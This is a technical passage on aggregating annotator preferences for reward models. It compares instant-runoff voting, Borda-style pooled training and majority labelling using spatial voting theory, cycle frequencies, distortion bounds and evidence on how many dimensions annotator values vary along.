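The economist Charles Plott showed in 1967 how special the exceptions are. Suppose annotators prefer the nearer of two answers. An answer at x wins the votes of everyone on its side of the line halfway between it and its rival. If the rival is very close, this line passes almost through x. So x is unbeatable only if no line through x has more than half the annotators on one side, which makes x a median in every direction. With an odd number of annotators at different positions, this generally means that one of them is at x and the others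 form pairs in opposite directions from it. Moving one annotator slightly out of line breaks this pattern.

Three annotators are enough for a cycle. In one example, they are at the corners A, B and C of an equilateral triangle with side length 1. Answer p is a third of the way from A to B, q is a third of the way from B to C, and r is a third of the way from C to A.

| Annotator | Distance to p | Distance to q | Distance to r | Ranking |
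|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.67 | p, r, q |
| B | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.88 | q, p, r |
| C | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.33 | r, q, p |

Two of the three annotators prefer p to r, two prefer r to q, and two prefer q to p, so majority preferences form a cycle. If the corners instead hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a larger pool, the cycle remains and the rules disagree. Plurality and pooled training choose p. IRV removes r and then chooses q by 60% to 40%. Majority labelling gives all three answers the same score, because each wins one pairwise contest.

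An answer at the centre of the triangle would be everyone's second choice and would beat p, q and r, so a cycle among those three doesn't rule out a Condorcet winner. But the centre would lose by two votes to one to an answer midway between A and B, which is closer to both of them.

Further votes can move the winner far from all three annotators. Annotators A and B are each as far from any point as from its mirror image across the line AB, so both prefer an answer slightly nearer to them than the mirror image over the original point. Three such majority votes, starting from the centre and reflecting across AB, then BC, then CA, lead to an answer about 1.5 from the centre and more than 1.1 from every annotator. All three annotators prefer the centre, which is 0.58 from each of them. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved more generally in 1976 that when no position is a median in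 every direction, a chain of majority votes can lead from any position to any other.

McKelvey's theorem covers every possible position, whereas a slate has only a handful of responses. Many idealised populations also produce no majority cycles. If annotators are spread evenly over a box, or follow a bell curve around a point, every line through the centre divides them in half. The answer nearer the centre then wins every head-to-head vote, because the centre, and therefore most annotators, are on its side of the line halfway between the two answers. In these populations, majority labelling ranks all the answers from most moderate to most extreme, as it does when values have one dimension, and IRV can at best match its top choice.

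### How likely cycles are

A reward model's scores cannot match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example with three responses, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by two thirds to one third. To fit these majorities, the Bradley-Terry formula requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69, for each pair. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but gaps around a loop must add up to zero. Using IRV doesn't remove the conflict, because whichever response wins, a majority prefers another one.

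Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that cycles become almost certain on large slates, under certain assumptions. With n responses and at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere on the slate is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the simplest version, each annotator independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. In the more general version, each response has a weight. An annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses, with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than the rest.

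These assumptions leave out the structure that prevents cycles. In both versions, an annotator's first choice doesn't help predict the rest of their ranking beyond what the weights imply. In a spatial model, by contrast, someone who likes one answer best will also tend to like similar answers. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of annotators, the probability of a cycle is zero for any number of responses.

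The result also counts a slate as cyclic if any three of its responses form a cycle, and nine responses contain 84 trios. For a single trio, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the ways to divide annotators among the six rankings give a cycle. They also proved that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the slate size n grows, roughly as 1/√n for three annotators and closer to 1/n for a large pool. This proof matters more for choosing a top response, but it rests on the same assumptions.

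Cycles seem to be much rarer in elections. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, cites two large studies that found them only occasionally in real data. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, describe a cycle in the 2021 race for a Minneapolis city council seat. Among the last three candidates, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon head to head, Gordon beat Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab. IRV eliminated Gordon and elected Worlobah over Arab by 4,056 votes to 4,037.

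The number of cycles a reward model encounters also depends on how finely it distinguishes responses. Dong and colleagues divide the model's error into error from treating different responses as the same and error from cycles that no set of scores can fit. A more detailed internal representation reduces the first error but can increase the second, because it reveals disagreements that a coarser one hides. In their experiments on synthetic and real preference data, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

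When there is no Condorcet winner, a small set of answers can partly replace one. *The Condorcet dimension of metric spaces*, by Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel, shows that when voters and candidates lie in two dimensions, there is always a set of at most three candidates such that fewer than half the voters prefer any given candidate outside the set to every member of it. This holds when voters measure distance by adding the differences on the two dimensions or by taking the larger difference. Such a set could help a developer who wants to show users several answers, but a reward model must still rank one of them first.

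### Why the exclusion zone disappears

On a line, the last moderate answer on a slate has at most two neighbours, one on each side, so it always keeps more than a third of first choices. In a plane, other answers can surround it. Tomlinson and colleagues proved in 2025 that if annotators are spread evenly over a box with two or more dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone except the whole box. The result holds for straight-line distance and for city-block distance, which adds up the differences on each dimension.

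The proof uses the Condorcet Chain Lemma, which relies on two facts about exclusion zones. Any zone must contain the centre of the box, because the centre would beat any other member of the zone on a slate of two. If a zone contains a position, it must also contain every position that can win on a slate that includes that position.

The task is then to find a chain of slates in which each slate's winner appears on the next slate and loses there. If the centre loses on the first slate and a corner wins on the last, any zone must contain that corner. A corner at best ties with any other position in a two-way vote, so the zone must contain all the other positions too.

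For a square with sides of length 1, four slates are enough. The positions below satisfy the conditions in the proof.

| Answers on the slate | First choices | IRV removes first | Possible winner | Winner's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), (0.1, 0.5), (0.9, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1), (0.5, 0.9) | 16%, then 21% each | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.40 |
| (0.5, 0.1), (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) | 30%, 35%, 35% | (0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 |
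| (0, 0.5), (0, 0.18), (0, 0.82) | 32%, 34%, 34% | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.82) | 0.59 |
| (0, 0.82), (0, 0), (1, 1) | 31.7%, 32.6%, 35.7% | (0, 0.82) | (0, 0) | 0.71 |

The listed winner needs a favourable tie-break on each slate, which is enough because an exclusion zone must hold however ties are broken. (The published proof gives one corner on the last slate as (0, 1), but its vote shares are those for (0, 0).) For boxes with more dimensions, the proof works on two dimensions at a time and moves the winner to the edge of each dimension in turn. A long, thin rectangle needs a longer chain because it is closer to a line.

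No single slate in the chain includes both the centre and a winning corner. On the first slate, IRV removes the centre only if the four outer answers are within about 0.45 of it. So although the theorem rules out a guarantee like the one that holds on a line, it doesn't show that an answer at the centre could lose to one at a corner.

### Irregular populations

Some populations with more than one dimension do have an exclusion zone. Tomlinson and colleagues construct one from a bar 8 units long and 0.1 high, with a large triangle on top of its left end and a smaller one hanging below its right end. Annotators are spread evenly over the whole shape, with about 61% of them in the large triangle, and they rank answers by city-block distance. The zone covers everything except a region at the right-hand end. When only one answer in the zone is left, everyone in the large triangle prefers it to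 all the answers outside, so it has a majority and wins.

This zone favours the larger group rather than the centre. IRV can't choose an answer from the smaller group's end, but it can choose one from the far tip of the large triangle. The same happens when annotators form two very distant groups of unequal size, whichever distance measure they use. Tomlinson and colleagues don't know whether any connected shape in more than one dimension has a zone when annotators use straight-line distance.

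They also looked for zones in friendship networks from 56 New Jersey middle schools, assuming that students prefer candidates who are fewer links away. Such networks are irregular, as real annotator pools probably are. In 23 schools, there was no zone smaller than the whole network. The other 33 probably had approximate zones. If a random slate includes someone from an approximate zone, the winner comes from that zone at least 99% of the time. But these zones contained 95% of the students on average, so they excluded few possible winners.

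In a small pool, an exclusion zone may depend on how the count handles ties. Birmpas, Habibi and colleagues (2026), in *A Tractability Boundary for Exclusion Zones in Instant-Runoff Voting*, give an example with three voters arranged in a row. Under their fixed rule for ties, the middle position is an exclusion zone by itself. It is no longer one if voters split their votes between equally close candidates and elimination ties can be broken either way.

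### Moderation without a guarantee

An exclusion zone is a guarantee about every possible slate, so IRV may lose it and still be more moderate than plurality on a typical slate. With three answers on a line, IRV is never less moderate than plurality, and the same argument works in any number of dimensions if the population is symmetric about its centre. The argument doesn't extend to four or more answers, because IRV may then eliminate the plurality winner before the last round.

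The most direct test for larger slates would be to simulate elections in two or more dimensions and compare how far the winners are from the centre. McCune and Wilson ran a related test with three candidates. For each of several populations, they simulated 100,000 elections with 4,001 voters and recorded how often IRV chose the worst candidate by some standard. One standard is the largest total distance from the voters. Another is the lowest Borda score, which in reward modelling belongs to the response that pooled training would rank last.

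| Population | Largest total distance | Lowest Borda score | Most last places |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension, one peak | 0.19% | 1.74% | 0% |
| One dimension, two peaks | 0.69% | 8.86% | 0% |
| Two dimensions, one peak on each | 0.11% | 0.33% | 1.27% |
| Two dimensions, two peaks on each | 2.70% | 12.08% | 8.53% |

The last column shows another guarantee that holds in one dimension but not in two. On a line, nobody ranks the middle one of three candidates last. The candidate with the most last places therefore has a majority of the last places and loses every head-to-head vote, so IRV can't elect that candidate. In two dimensions IRV can, but it did so in only about 1% of elections when each dimension had a single peak. By the other two standards, IRV chose the worst candidate less often in two dimensions than in one.

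The results were worse when both dimensions had two peaks, so that voters formed four clusters at the corners of a square. IRV chose the candidate with the lowest Borda score in about one election in eight. McCune and Wilson found that such results usually come from a centre squeeze. Incomplete rankings raised the first column's figure for this population from 2.7% to 21.2%. In those simulations, each voter had a 35% chance of ranking only one candidate.

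McCune and Wilson also examined 401 American elections, with each reduced to its last three candidates and incomplete ballots filled in. IRV elected the candidate ranked last by the most voters in 2.7% of these elections, and the candidate with the lowest Borda score in only one election. These figures measure how often IRV elects a very poor candidate, so they leave open whether its winners are closer to the centre on average than those of plurality or Borda.

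### Several clusters around a compromise

The four-cluster result is easiest to explain when the clusters are tight. Suppose annotators form k equal clusters, all the same distance apart. The clusters are then at the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three clusters and a regular tetrahedron for four. The slate has one answer at each corner and one at the centre.

All annotators rank their own corner first and the centre second. In a head-to-head vote between the centre and any one corner, only that corner's cluster prefers the corner, so the centre wins with a share of

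(k − 1)/k

That is 67% for three clusters, 75% for four and 90% for ten. The centre has an advantage only when there are more than two clusters, because with two it ties with each corner.

The centre is nevertheless no annotator's first choice, so IRV eliminates it in the first round. A corner answer then wins, although everyone outside that corner's cluster prefers the centre. Pooled training and majority labelling both choose the centre. With four clusters, its Borda score is 0.75, compared with 0.44 for each corner, if annotators split evenly between equally distant answers.

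Looser clusters don't necessarily help the central answer survive. Suppose three clusters in a plane follow round bell curves of equal width. The central answer never gets more than about 15% of first choices, however wide the curves are. It would need more than 25% to avoid finishing last of the four answers, so IRV always removes it first.

A separate group of annotators at the centre can keep the central answer from being eliminated if they make up more than 1/(k + 1) of the pool, which is 25% with three clusters and 10% with nine. But the central answer then has more first choices than any corner answer, so plurality chooses it too. IRV therefore does no better than plurality when the clusters are equal in size and each has its own answer.

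IRV can do better when clusters are unequal in size and some have no answer on the slate. Suppose four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron hold 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of annotators, and the slate has answers only for the two largest clusters and the centre. Annotators in the other two clusters rank the centre first, which gives it 35%. Plurality chooses the largest cluster's answer, with 40%. IRV removes the second cluster's answer, that cluster's 25% goes to the centre, and the centre wins by 60% to 40%.

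This result depends on the two smaller clusters having no answer of their own on the slate. If each had one, again no annotator would rank the centre first, so IRV would eliminate it in the first round. The largest cluster's answer would then win, assuming annotators split evenly between equally distant answers. Pooled training and majority labelling choose the centre on both slates. So here too, switching to IRV helps only a developer who would otherwise train on favourites, and only if some clusters have no answer on the slate.

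### Worst-case distance from the annotators

Another way to compare rules beyond one dimension is by how far the chosen answer is from the annotators in total. The metric distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

total distance from annotators to the chosen answer / smallest total distance for any answer on the slate

A distortion of 1 means the rule always chooses the best answer by this standard. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports that no rule can have a distortion below 3 unless it uses chance, because rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) reports that researchers eventually found rules that achieve 3.

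*Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2021) compares the worst cases for the common voting rules.

| Rule | Training procedure with this order | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Favourites only | 2n − 1, even on a line |
| Borda | Pooled Bradley-Terry | 2n − 1, even on a line |
| Copeland | Majority labelling | 5, reached in two dimensions |
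| IRV | None of the usual ones | Bounded on a line, grows with n and the number of dimensions elsewhere |

The figure for plurality comes from vote splitting. Suppose eight of nine answers are at almost the same point and the ninth is 2 units away. Eight ninths of the annotators are at the crowded point and divide their votes equally among the eight answers. The rest are halfway between that point and the ninth answer, and slightly prefer the ninth, which wins narrowly. The annotators' average distance is 17/9 from the winner and 1/9 from each of the other answers, a ratio of 17. IRV avoids this vote splitting, as it does with other near-duplicates.

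IRV's worst-case distortion depends on the number of dimensions. Skowron and Elkind showed in 2017 that, with no limit on dimensions, it grows at least as fast as √(log n) and no faster than log n, where n is the number of answers. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in d dimensions it grows no faster than d × log(log n), and that on a line it stays below a fixed limit for any n. They suspect that the log(log n) factor is unnecessary, which would make the bound depend only on the number of dimensions.

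The number of dimensions affects how far votes can move when IRV transfers them. In a few dimensions, a small region cannot hold many answers that are all far apart, so most supporters of an eliminated answer have a next choice nearby. In many dimensions, a large number of answers can all be far from one another, like the corners of a simplex, and repeated transfers can move votes further and further from the best answer.

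By this standard, IRV has a much better worst case than pooled training when slates are very large, and majority labelling is safer than either when there are many dimensions. But the bounds for IRV leave out constant factors, so they don't show how it compares on a slate of four to nine responses.

Total distance also makes IRV's mistake with equal clusters look less serious than the head-to-head votes do. Choosing a corner of the simplex instead of the centre multiplies the total distance by

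√(2(k − 1)/k)

This ratio is 1.15 for three clusters and 1.22 for four, and it never exceeds 1.42. The increase is modest because one cluster gets exactly the answer it wants, which partly offsets the longer distance to everyone else. This failure therefore matters less to a developer who cares about annotators' average distance from the chosen answer than to one who wants the answer nearest the centre.

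## How many dimensions and clusters human preference data contain

How well IRV protects moderate answers depends on whether annotators' values vary along one dimension, vary along several or fall into separate clusters. Nobody seems to have directly measured which of these is true of people who annotate written responses. Indirect evidence from personalised reward models, values surveys and rankings of other things, such as images, suggests that annotators differ in several ways at once, some of which concern style more than values.

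### Personal reward models built from shared parts

Training a separate reward model for each person would take far more data than most people will provide. Low-rank reward modelling instead learns a few functions that everyone shares and gives each annotator their own weights. The reward that annotator i assigns to response y for prompt x is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + w_i2 φ_2(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y)

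where φ_1 to φ_K are the shared functions and the w's are the annotator's weights. One function might score conciseness and another formality, to take the examples in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). Training fits the functions and weights together, using the Bradley-Terry formula with each annotator's own reward. For a new annotator, the developer keeps the functions fixed and estimates only the weights.

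If a reward model that uses each annotator's earlier choices predicts their later ones much better than one pooled reward model does, the annotators' disagreements must have a pattern. Random mistakes would not help predict later choices.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the method on two groups of real people. One group came from PRISM, in which participants from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The other was 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Bose and colleagues chose the number of functions by testing values from 2 to 50 on held-out data, but they don't report the value.

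For *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) needed several people's opinions of the same pair of responses. PRISM lacks these, so they had a language model role-play PRISM participants and collected 50 simulated judgments per prompt. They report AUC-ROC, which measures how well predicted scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones.

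*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated annotators who like or dislike each of 13 text features, such as length or number of adverbs.

| Study | Annotators | Functions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 1,286 PRISM participants | Not reported | 71.0%, against 62.5% for pooled training |
| Bose and colleagues | 40 judges of Reddit summaries | Not reported | 66.5%, against 63.7% for pooled training |
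| Shenfeld and colleagues | Simulated PRISM participants | Little gain beyond 6 | AUC-ROC 10–15% above pooled training |
| Barreto and colleagues | Simulated, with 13 traits | 32 were enough | About 70% after ten examples per person |

The only studies that give a number of functions used simulated annotators, so there is no good count for real ones. The figure of six partly reflects how a language model simulates people's choices. The figure of 32 is well above the 13 traits that Barreto and colleagues built into their annotators, so the number of functions that works best isn't a count of the ways people differ.

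The results for real people show that some disagreement is stable. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues had an average of fewer than four comparisons per person, but learning personal weights from them still raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. The gain on Reddit summaries was only 2.8 points. People probably have more lasting differences over values, which PRISM focuses on, than over summaries.

Much of the variation may still be about style, and a preference for short answers is weak evidence of whether someone's values are moderate or extreme. Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the functions learned from another simulated dataset, and the labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". They had built similar traits into the data, so this doesn't show that real people differ mainly in these ways. But after making 15 comparisons each, 28 volunteers preferred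 responses personalised with these functions to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time.

### Why a few functions need not form a line

The spatial model on a line is itself a low-rank model with two functions. Suppose responses and annotators have positions between 0 and 1, and an annotator at a gives a response at y the reward −(y − a)². Then

−(y − a)² = a × [−(y − 1)²] + (1 − a) × [−y²] + a(1 − a)

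The expressions in square brackets are the rewards of annotators at 1 and at 0. The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect any comparison. An annotator at 0.3 therefore ranks responses by 30% of the reward at 1 plus 70% of the reward at 0. In d dimensions, the same calculation takes d + 1 reward functions, so six could describe annotators spread over five dimensions, where IRV generally has no useful exclusion zone.

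Two functions can also describe annotators whose preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose one rewards brevity and the other detail. A short response scores 1 for brevity and 0 for detail, a long response scores 0 and 1, and a mediocre medium-length response scores 0.4 on both.

| Weight on brevity | Short | Medium | Long | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | short, medium, long |
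| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 | short, long, medium |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | long, medium, short |

Each response is ranked last by one of the three annotators. Single-peaked preferences never put the middle response last, so no ordering of the responses along a line makes all three annotators' preferences single-peaked. The medium response is a compromise in length, but the annotator with the most balanced weights likes it least. That annotator would rank it first if it scored 0.6 on both functions.

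Majorities still can't form a cycle in this example. As the weight on brevity rises, any two responses swap places at most once, so the annotator with the median weight agrees with the majority in every comparison. Cycles become possible if weights can be negative, as they can in the method of Shenfeld and colleagues and in Freedman's version. For example, three annotators could have the weights (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and three responses the scores a = (3, 0), b = (−2, 2) and c = (−1, −3). The annotators would then rank the responses a, c, b; b, a, c; and c, b, a. By two votes to one, a beats c, c beats b, and b beats a. With three functions, a cycle is possible even if all the weights are positive.

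Bose and colleagues also tested PAL, an earlier method that, like the spatial model, represents each annotator as an ideal point. On PRISM, PAL predicted the choices of people in the training data with 70.8% accuracy, close to LoRe's 71.0%. For new people, PAL's accuracy fell to 59.0%, while LoRe's stayed at 71.0%. PAL used a learned space with hundreds of dimensions and had very little data on each person, so this isn't a fair test of the line model.

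### When a line is a good description

The line model can apply to a slate even if annotators differ in many dimensions. Suppose annotators prefer nearer responses and all the responses on the slate lie on one straight line. By Pythagoras' theorem, an annotator's squared distance to a response is

(distance along the line)² + (distance from the annotator to the line)²

The second part is the same for every response, so only the annotator's position along the line affects the ranking. All the earlier results for a line then hold, with the median and the degree of polarisation measured along it. Responses that differ only in political stance could lie on a line. If they also differ in tone or accuracy, they probably won't, and annotators who share a political position may rank them differently.

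The best-known evidence for a single dimension comes from the US Congress, where the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found that a left-right scale accounts for most roll-call votes. But members of Congress often vote with their party, and Philip Converse argued in 1964 that ordinary Americans' opinions on different issues were much more loosely connected. The liberal-to-conservative self-ratings that McCune and colleagues used in their simulations don't settle whether one dimension is enough to describe the public's opinions, because they don't show how well a person's place on the scale predicts their other opinions.

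So the line model is most plausible for prompts about familiar partisan disputes, when the responses take recognisably left, right and intermediate positions. Even then, annotators could reject a balanced response for being vague, as in the example with the medium-length response.

### Countries, clusters and topics

Researchers can look for clusters among annotators only if the dataset identifies each annotator. PRISM does, but its median participant had only six conversations, compared with 26 for the median annotator in the Community Alignment dataset. Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

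The main evidence on how values are distributed comes from Zhang and colleagues' separate survey in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 prompts. For prompts about traditional and secular values, the researchers scored a secular choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, then averaged each person's scores. They did the same for self-expression and security, leaving out cases where the person chose the language model's default response.

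In every country, the averages had a single peak near the balanced position. All four quadrants contained substantial numbers of people, including traditional people who favoured self-expression and secular people who favoured security. If the two dimensions amounted to one line, two opposite quadrants would be almost empty. Taken at face value, the results suggest a broad cloud in two dimensions, with more variation within countries than a set of national clusters would have.

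However, averaging can create both patterns. Each person saw about seven prompts for each dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. If people picked the secular or traditional response at random each time and never chose the balanced one, about 88% of them would still average between 0.25 and 0.75. If they also chose at random on the other dimension, they would end up in all four quadrants. A stronger test would check whether people's averages on half the prompts match their averages on the other half. The survey also used responses written to represent these two dimensions, so it could not reveal others.

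Clusters may be clearer on particular topics. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about whether to keep special privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. The groups were divided, though a two-option question can make a continuous range of opinion look like two clusters.

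### How often majority preferences form cycles

There seem to be no published figures on how often a slate of written responses has a Condorcet winner, how often majorities form cycles, or how often annotators' rankings are single-peaked. Liu and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, cycles become almost certain on large slates, but this doesn't establish how common cycles are in practice.

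The closest measurement comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which two groups of five professional designers compared graphic designs from four AI models. They judged the designs on nine criteria, such as typography and colour, with 80 prompts for each. Zhu and colleagues also calculated how often cycles occur in older datasets, using samples of the same size (five people ranking four items).

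| What people ranked | Slates with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated graphic designs | 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion |
| AI-generated images, mostly photographic in style | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Across all nine criteria, 84 of the 720 sets of designs (about 12%) had a cycle. With five people and no tied rankings, a set without a cycle must have a Condorcet winner, so at least 88% of the sets had one. The true share is probably higher, since one design can beat the other three while those three form a cycle.

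Five people are too few to say much about a larger population. About 47% of the comparisons between designs split three votes to two. If 60% of all designers prefer one image, a majority of a random group of five will prefer the other about 32% of the time. Some of the observed cycles could therefore disappear in a larger group, and new ones could appear.

Agreement also varied with the criterion. The average correlation between two designers' rankings was 0.10 for colour harmony and 0.22 for whether an image contained the text the prompt asked for. People may agree more when a prompt sets a standard they can check. If so, the choice of voting rule would matter less for factual questions than for questions of taste.

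Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the designers didn't form factions doesn't follow from the low frequency of cycles. If five people belong to two factions, and everyone in a faction has the same ranking, at least three people share a ranking and win every majority vote, so no cycle is possible however much the factions disagree. Cycles require at least three different rankings, so these results can't rule out the two-sided polarisation that makes IRV eliminate a central answer.

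A test of single-peakedness would be easy to run on suitable data. For a given order of four responses along a line, 8 of the 24 possible rankings are single-peaked. There are 12 different orders, if an order and its reverse count as the same, so the chance that five random rankings all fit one of them is at most

12 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 4.9%

A much higher share in real data would be evidence for the line model. The group-discussion data that Delemazure used to study clones could be used to test this, because five people ranked four statements on each slate. Community Alignment couldn't, because its annotators picked only their favourite response, and any response on a line can be someone's favourite.

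### Noise and several acceptable answers

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often answer questions without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. Some disagreement in preference data therefore has nothing to do with values. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful on 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

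Purely random rankings would do less damage in a large pool. If some annotators rank a slate at random, their votes split evenly among the remaining responses in every IRV round. The margins shrink, but the expected order of elimination stays the same, as does the expected winner under plurality, pooled training or majority labelling. Errors matter mainly when few people judge each slate or when the errors lean in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues found. Removing inconsistent annotators could introduce another bias if they also tend to hold different values.

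Annotators may also disagree about which response is best while agreeing that several are acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts drawn from topics in local online discussions. Three people judged each prompt, and each person could accept any number of responses. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by at least two judges. For example, a question about the date of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers: 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

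Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If each judge had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-approved responses, which is close to the observed 79%. The 79% figure therefore shows that people were often willing to accept more than one response, but not that each response had support from a distinct cultural group. The participants' written explanations are better evidence of distinct cultural support, though there were only 20 participants.

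Chua and colleagues also report that picking the response with the most approvals makes the first response look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the other two. Yet the three responses had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, respectively. The first response's lead may come mostly from how the researchers broke ties, which are common with only three judges. If ties went to the response listed first, random approvals at the same overall rate would give it about 56 wins.

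The study can't show whether people accept moderate answers more widely than extreme ones. The three responses were meant to agree, disagree and take a balanced position, but the language models that wrote them didn't always do so. If annotators find a balanced response acceptable but slightly prefer one that takes their side, they will rank the balanced response second, and the ranking won't record how small the difference is. IRV could then eliminate a response that nearly everyone would have accepted.

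## Turning an elimination count into a reward model

With only two responses, IRV is the same as a majority vote. To get a different result, a developer must have annotators rank at least three responses at a time, but many preference datasets contain only pairs. IRV also produces only a winner, so the developer needs a way to turn that result into scores.

### The ballots IRV needs

The earlier example with two annotators showed that pairwise totals don't determine an IRV count. The table gives two pools of 100 annotators with the same pairwise totals but different IRV winners.

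| Ranking, best to worst | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 47 | 12 |
| b, a, c | 18 | 53 |
| c, b, a | 35 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 35 |

In both pools, 53 annotators prefer b to a, 65 prefer a to c and 65 prefer b to c. Pooled training and majority labelling therefore put b first in both. IRV eliminates b first in pool 1, where b has only 18 first choices, and picks a. It picks b in pool 2 because b has a majority of first choices there.

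Having people rank larger groups of responses doesn't solve the problem unless they rank all the responses together. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, proved that a developer with nine responses could know exactly how the population ranks every set of eight and still be unable to find the IRV winner. In the worst case, no method using only those rankings does better than picking a response at random. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny (discussed below) need only pairwise comparisons.

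Their proof uses a pool in which a and b are always adjacent in the ranking, with a random selection of the other responses above them. a comes before b when the number of responses above them is even, and after b when it is odd. So a is sometimes ranked first, but b never is. Swapping a and b everywhere gives a second pool, in which b is sometimes first and a never is. The two pools look identical when any one response is left out of the question, because the omission hides either the order of a and b or whether the number above them is odd or even.

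A developer can still avoid collecting full rankings, because each round of IRV uses only each annotator's favourite among the remaining responses. The developer could show one group of annotators all the responses, collect their favourites, drop the least popular response, and repeat with a new group. Nine responses would take at most eight rounds, each with its own sampling error.

Assumptions about preferences can also replace missing ballots. If preferences are single-peaked along a known order, nobody prefers both of a response's neighbours to it, so

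first-choice share of y = 1 − (share preferring its left neighbour) − (share preferring its right neighbour)

The rankings in both pools are single-peaked, with b in the middle in pool 1 and a in the middle in pool 2. A developer who knows which response is in the middle can run the count from the percentages. But the same information also reveals the Condorcet winner directly, so the developer has little reason to use IRV. For preferences that aren't single-peaked, Halpern and colleagues' survey cites a result that people's choices of the best of three responses identify their preferences almost completely, under certain assumptions about how people choose.

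### Close counts and lost winners

An IRV result can depend on a narrow margin in an early round. On the slate with answers at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.85, the answer at 0.4 survives the second round with 32.5% of first choices against 30% for the answer at 0.2. If the developer samples 100 annotators from the evenly spread population, IRV will eliminate 0.4 in that round about a third of the time, and with 1,000 annotators about 16% of the time. When 0.4 is eliminated, the winner is 0.2 or 0.85, at least 0.3 from the median. Majority labelling would put 0.4 first more than 99% of the time with 100 annotators, because its narrowest contest is 62.5% to 37.5%.

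Extra support can also make a winner lose. Suppose 37 annotators rank the answer at 0.2 first, 30 rank 0.5 first and 33 rank 0.8 first, and the supporters of 0.5 split their second choices evenly between the other two. IRV removes 0.5, and 0.2 wins by 52 to 48. Now suppose four annotators who ranked 0.8 first and 0.2 last put 0.2 first instead. The first choices become 41, 30 and 29, so IRV removes 0.8. All 29 of its remaining supporters prefer 0.5 to 0.2, so 0.5 wins by 59 to 41.

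Social choice theorists call this a failure of monotonicity. In this example, the failure helps the moderate answer. With three responses, it can never hurt a Condorcet winner, because extra support cannot put a Condorcet winner that has won the IRV count in last place or make it lose the final contest. The failure is still awkward for a developer who retrains as new judgments arrive, since an answer's score could fall because more people liked it.

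*Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) cites a study that found this kind of failure in 1 of 135 IRV elections, but in 1 of 13 competitive elections with three candidates. Theoretical estimates reach 51% when the top three are almost tied. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) reports three earlier cases among 182 American elections that went to a second round. It adds a fourth, in which 37 votes separated two candidates in the first round. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for slates of model responses. It could be higher than in elections because each slate has far fewer voters, which makes close counts more common.

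### Training on the elimination order

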